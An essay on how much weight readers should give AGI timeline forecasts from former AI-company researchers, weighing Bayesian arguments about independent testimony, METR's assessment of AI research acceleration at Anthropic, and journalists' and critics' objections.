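Both readers think that a former researcher would predict AGI 80% of the time if it were coming, but they disagree about what the researcher would say if it weren't. The first reader thinks the researcher would probably have predicted it anyway, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join OpenAI. The second thinks the researcher would have looked at the unpublished results and, four times out of five, said that AGI was further off. Knowing the researcher's role and access, which the label alone doesn't provide, helps a reader decide which assumption is closer to the truth.

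On the first reader's assumptions, the reader learns more from a former researcher who declines to make the forecast than from one who makes it. A former researcher would decline 20% of the time if AGI were coming and 40% if it weren't, so the reader's belief would fall from 20% to about 11%. Such a reader should have taken more notice of Karpathy's "decade" than of another early date, much as people in the experiments took more notice of speakers who said something unexpected.

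Reporters also choose whom to quote. Suppose five former researchers make up their minds independently, and a newspaper runs a story if any of them gives the early date. The story will appear 99.97% of the time if AGI is coming and about 99% of the time if it isn't. A reader who learns only that at least one former researcher gave the early date should raise their estimate that AGI is coming from 20% to 20.2%.

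These calculations also apply only to readers who haven't examined the argument. Someone who has already adjusted their belief after working through Aschenbrenner's estimates of compute and efficiency shouldn't adjust it again by the full amount for his having worked at OpenAI, since the credential can then add only information that the published argument leaves out.

### Why a second colleague adds less

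Now suppose a second former OpenAI researcher makes the same forecast. The increase depends on how the second person reached it.

| | Reader who assumes 80% and 60% | Reader who assumes 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any forecast | 20% | 20% |
| After one forecast | 25% | 50% |
| After a second from someone who always agrees with the first | 25% | 50% |
| After a second that is fully independent | 31% | 80% |

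In the last row, "independent" means that if we already knew whether AGI is coming, learning one person's forecast wouldn't help us predict the other's. Two independent forecasters can still usually agree, because both are responding to the same truth. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

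Colleagues will usually fall between the two rows. If the second researcher echoes the first 90% of the time when the forecast is true and 85% of the time when it is false, the more cautious reader goes from 25% to about 26%. Treating colleagues as independent would be a much bigger mistake for the other reader, who would go from 20% to 80% after hearing from two people in the same office.

Former colleagues have often seen the same unpublished results and heard the same explanations of them. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner overlapped at OpenAI for about a year, and Aschenbrenner says planning for AGI by 2027–2028 was not an unusual idea there at the time. If both took 2027 partly from conversations at the company, a reader who treats their forecasts as independent counts some of the evidence twice. But Kokotajlo had expected AGI around 2029 before he joined, and Aschenbrenner published his own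 calculation, so they weren't copying each other.

The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes asking whether, before hearing from the experts, one should have expected them to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one expert's belief alone. By this test, a third or fourth safety researcher from the same team adds little by saying that AGI is close, while a colleague known for doubting short timelines would add more by saying so.

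In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement is sometimes informative. If capable people with access to the same results could have followed any of several forecasters and chose Kokotajlo, their choice is some evidence that he is a good forecaster. It is weaker evidence if they chose him because they already expected AGI soon.

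A second colleague can also confirm that the first is telling the truth about the company, as Evan Hubinger did for Coxon.

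## Objections to the framing, and the replies

Critics of AGI forecasts may challenge either the forecast itself or the forecaster's authority. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". That criticism of the scenario would be just as strong if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI. The same is true of Farhadi's remark to Roose about scientific evidence. Coxon's critics instead focused on how long he had been at Anthropic, which has no bearing on whether AI will get out of control.

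Marcus has a stake in the argument too. In December 2024, Mind Matters quoted him recalling that he was ridiculed in 2022 and 2023, when he thought generative AI was wildly overhyped, but was confident the truth would come out. Someone who has held a position through years of ridicule may be slow to give it up. Readers have no more reason to dismiss him for this than to accept Kokotajlo's dates because he resigned from OpenAI.

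The objections that follow concern the credential. Each could be right even if AGI arrives next year.

### How much do insiders know?

In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had been assuring people that larger models would keep getting better for several more years. A month later, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that this sudden change of story showed the leaders had been guessing like everyone else, and urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders.

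They first considered why anyone should trust an insider more. Insiders know how unreleased models perform, but several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models and methods, so the three put this advantage at a few months at most, which is minor in a three-year forecast. They think universities have as much technical expertise as companies, and that AI forecasts don't need much of it because they consist of crude trend extrapolation. Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude fit that description fairly well. Business and social questions, such as whether an even larger model would pay for itself, matter at least as much as technical ones.

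One objection is that insiders' commercial incentives matter much more than their credentials. The example given is Ilya Sutskever, who had reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money. By late 2024 he was running a startup with far less capital and saying that the age of scaling was over.

This argument about money works best against executives. It is much weaker against Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and put his shares at risk, though it fits Aschenbrenner, who has a hedge fund. The argument about information applies to both men.

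According to Narayanan and colleagues, insiders had long hinted that outsiders would share their fears if they knew what insiders knew. The three write that when whistleblowers came forward, most turned out to be relying on the same speculation as everyone else. In a footnote, they limit this claim to knowledge about the safety of AI models and concede that whistleblowers did reveal new facts about OpenAI's safety processes. The concession matters because a former employee can be an excellent witness to how a company treats its staff without knowing more than anyone else about when AGI will arrive.

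Their weakest claim is that industry leaders predict AI badly. Their only example is a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars, and they suggest that somebody should analyse all the predictions prominent insiders made over the previous ten years, so they judged the record before anyone had compiled it. Todd's comparison is evidence against this claim, since company leaders came closest to the truth, though it covers only about 18 months.

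Some of their own expectations have held up well. They warned that it was too early to declare scaling dead and expected rapid short-term gains from models that reason at length before answering. They also thought the problems keeping such models from working well as agents looked fairly easy to solve.

They were too doubtful about how far this would go, writing that it remained to be seen whether any real-world problem would benefit from a model generating millions of tokens. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate that, by March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours. The estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.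 Within two months she considered that much too conservative.

Two of the three have since restated their position with a new co-author. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that this will set the pace of change. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

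Narayanan and Kapoor have commitments of their own. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and their newsletter now has the same name. The November essay announces a research organisation, STABL, built around the idea that institutions slow AI's effects. If AI overcame those institutions in two years, STABL would lose its premise. To their credit, they plan to repeat the research test regularly with better models, and the results could contradict their view.

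### What METR's access established

The obvious reply to Narayanan and colleagues is that people inside AI companies see unreleased models and internal data, which are valuable evidence. But outsiders can't tell how much of this most former employees saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better test of the value of inside access, because METR described its access in detail.

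Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and how much Anthropic's staff used AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

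The main result was that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the figure depends on the method of measurement.

| Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of test scores, main estimate | 1.9 |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
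| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR was more confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives some indication of how much of this an outsider could have worked out, by comparing the index with and without the newest internal models. Using only models the public can buy, a reader could still argue that the Mythos model was an unusual jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, but including them moved the number only from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published,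 to about 1.9.

The wording of Anthropic's reports is a better example of inside knowledge. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the effect at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

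The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at exactly this point. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company must consider whether progress has become twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. After reading the private material, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. So from August until early November, some Anthropic employees knew that the company might already have crossed this threshold, while a sentence available to the public suggested that it had not. Narayanan and colleagues were wrong on this point, because insiders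 did know something important.

They were closer to right about how long such an advantage lasts. The public learned the essentials about three months later. Three months is only 8% of the three-year forecast they used as an example, but 25% of a one-year forecast. As forecasters come to expect AGI sooner, only recent access becomes more valuable, and Kokotajlo had been out of OpenAI for 31 months when METR published.

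The kind of access matters as well. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A former employee's recollection of how fast things felt is much closer to that survey than to the data METR examined in the autumn.

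Some internal data is public anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discloses that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Even a genuine inside figure like this can mislead people who don't know what it measures. A reader might conclude that research is going eight times as fast, while METR's estimate for progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast.

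Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have listened to the companies sooner. He notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone who believed the companies would have been closer. This is a fair point, but the companies were right about something they could measure. It doesn't follow that their employees, or people who left years ago, can predict when AGI will arrive.

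Even when access is documented, readers still have to rely on trust, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. METR also needs the companies' permission to do such work, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

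Even so, a reader knows when METR had inside access, what kinds of material it saw, who could censor it and that the censorship affected important evidence. Few readers of a story about a "former OpenAI researcher" know any of those things about the researcher. Cotra's post is a good model for individuals. She works at METR, so a headline could accurately have called her a "METR researcher" and left readers to assume that she had seen everything. She says in her opening lines that she did not work on the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

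### Leaving a company without leaving its ideas

The word "former" invites readers to treat a forecaster as an outsider. The blogger SE Gyges, in a long response to *AI 2027*, argued that Kokotajlo was still close to OpenAI in his views, and that his quarrel with the company looked like an argument over minor changes to its bureaucracy. Someone who resigns over safety disagrees with the company about at least one serious matter, but may well share its view of everything else, including what counts as a safety concern.

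Gyges finds OpenAI's assumptions throughout the scenario and concludes that it reads like a version of OpenAI's business plan. The fictional company OpenBrain wins mainly because it has the most computing power, which Gyges considers a preoccupation of OpenAI's. Its American rivals hardly appear, and in one ending the government takes computing power from them and gives it to OpenBrain. Only the American AI might turn out to be safe, so making AI safe and beating China become the same goal.

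Gyges also points to JD Vance, the American vice-president, who told Ross Douthat that he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance replied that he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Gyges wrote that if Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to make a pause more likely, they had failed.

People who answered Gyges online made several good points. One noted that the authors explicitly deny recommending the future they describe, and argued that the story would work equally well if OpenBrain were some other company. Another found Vance's answer encouraging because he didn't rule out a pause, after a decade in which American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China. Gyges also conceded misreading a claim that AI would make OpenBrain's progress 50% faster, which meant faster than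 the same company without AI assistants, not faster than its competitors.

Gyges still doubted that coding assistants would help that much so early, a doubt that looks weaker after METR's findings at Anthropic. Gyges also argues more broadly that nobody can predict when a line of AI research will produce results, so Gyges would have found any dated scenario unjustified, whoever wrote it.

Calling *AI 2027* a business plan goes too far. In one of its two endings, the company's product kills everyone, and few companies would want investors to read that. Kokotajlo also can't have learned his short timelines at OpenAI, because he expected AGI around 2029 before he joined. Eli Lifland, who never worked there, helped write the scenario. Kokotajlo and OpenAI more likely drew on the same ideas, which were circulating before he arrived.

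That answers the charge that OpenAI shaped his forecast, but it doesn't make him an independent check on the company. If he and OpenAI's leaders both expect AGI soon because they accepted similar arguments years ago, his agreement with them adds little evidence that AGI is near, however bitterly they parted. Gyges is right on this narrower point. Readers can take Kokotajlo's resignation as evidence that he will criticise OpenAI when he disagrees with it, but not as evidence that he has tested the beliefs he shares with it.

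### Should journalists talk about AGI at all?

Max Read, a journalist who writes the newsletter Read Max, thinks the problem starts before a reporter chooses whom to quote. In a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Q&A* (2025), published six days after *AI 2027*, he said that "AGI" has no widely accepted definition that anyone could measure. He also objected to the idea that everyone will agree at a single moment that AGI has arrived. In his view, reporters who announce that AGI is coming "become part of the industry".

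He said that AI companies gain from this because talk of an economically transformative technology helps them raise money. He added that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time let OpenAI end the relationship once OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. He wanted journalists to describe what AI systems do and who is using them, rather than adopt the industry's framework. He conceded that people in the industry do talk about AGI. He also didn't claim that AI was useless, and he liked the comparison between AI and the printing press.

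The journalists on the other side thought missing the story was the greater danger. The interviewer summarised several of their views for Read. Kevin Roose had written that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". Casey Newton had argued that sceptics play down AI's abilities at their own risk. Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, reported that one person after another from AI companies and government had been telling him AGI would arrive within two or three years.

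Roose and Newton now look right about the size of the story. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who built their reputations on criticising AI hype, call the technology transformative. The two or three years Klein gave in March 2025 would end in early 2028, which is close to what many forecasters now expect. A journalist who had followed Read's advice could still have reported most of this, because Read asked for different words and more distance, not less coverage. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) makes a strong case against writers on the left who mock AI and refuse to think about its consequences, but Read isn't one of them.

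The AI Futures Project's more definite milestones, such as the Automated Coder, partly address his complaint about definitions. But they don't help readers when the headline still uses "AGI".

Read's objection is most persuasive against the kind of evidence Klein offered. A dozen people from AI companies and government may agree because they have seen the same results or because they talk to one another, and Klein's readers had no way to tell which. Quoting a former employee makes this problem harder to notice because the reporter seems to have gone outside the industry. The former employee may still use the same concepts and expect the same things as the people who stayed.

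None of the journalists is a detached observer. Read had written an article for New York magazine, whose owner licenses its articles to OpenAI. He asked the owner to exclude his article, but the owner's lawyers said that it couldn't, and that he couldn't find out how OpenAI would use the article. He signed anyway because he needed the money, and later estimated that the article was worth between $5 and $50 to OpenAI. Roose works for a newspaper that is suing OpenAI over copyright. He also presents a podcast with Newton, so their agreement about AGI is weaker evidence than agreement between two reporters who don't know each other.

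### Missing specifics and missing ties

Newton's criticism of the people who warned about AGI in June 2024 is more telling because he takes AGI seriously. On the day that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the *Right to Warn* letter, he asked in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* why they had given so few details. Roose had interviewed some of them for the Times, and Newton found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in that article: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

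Newton was sympathetic, and thought journalists and whistleblowers both do useful work when they warn about harms that haven't happened yet. He suggested that the letter lacked details because the signatories' agreements with their employers, which they were protesting, forbade them to say more. But he also complained that people who sign such letters seldom connect their fears to particular products or decisions, or describe what safe development would look like. He preferred Aschenbrenner's essay, published the same day, because Aschenbrenner at least argued at length, although Newton considered the essay's hypotheses untestable for now.

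Confidentiality may explain much of the silence, but no agreement forced later stories to leave out Kokotajlo's division at OpenAI. His job title was public, and the passage of Roose's article that Platformer quotes calls him "a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division", which is only a few words longer than "former OpenAI researcher".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has complained for years about a different omission. She argues that coverage of AI risk often leaves out the speakers' ties to effective altruism and to the rationalists, an overlapping community that has debated the dangers of superintelligence online since the 2000s. She takes a side too, as she thinks much of the fear is overblown and writes a newsletter called AI Panic.

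Several of the ties are easy to find. Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund, which gave money to causes that effective altruists favour. 80,000 Hours, which made the most popular video about *AI 2027* and interviewed Kokotajlo twice, grew out of the same movement. Someone who read the essay, watched the video and heard the interviews might reasonably think they were three separate sources of concern about AGI, although all three had roots in one fairly small community. Some coverage, including Roose's and Axios's, did mention such ties.

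The best reply to Weiss-Blatt is that a tie to a movement doesn't make anyone wrong. Many people became effective altruists because they were already worried about AI, so the belief may explain the membership. If reporters name such ties, they would also have to name the investors and allies of people who oppose regulation. Evan Hubinger and the other Anthropic employees who supported Coxon had first-hand knowledge of their company, whatever movements they belonged to. Weiss-Blatt's objection is therefore a much better reason not to treat members of the same community as independent sources than to disbelieve any one of them.

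A former employee could meet most of these complaints without breaking a promise. METR had to keep most of its best evidence secret, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner could do something similar in a paragraph by describing the general kind of material they saw and how old it was when they published. Reporters could add who funds them now.
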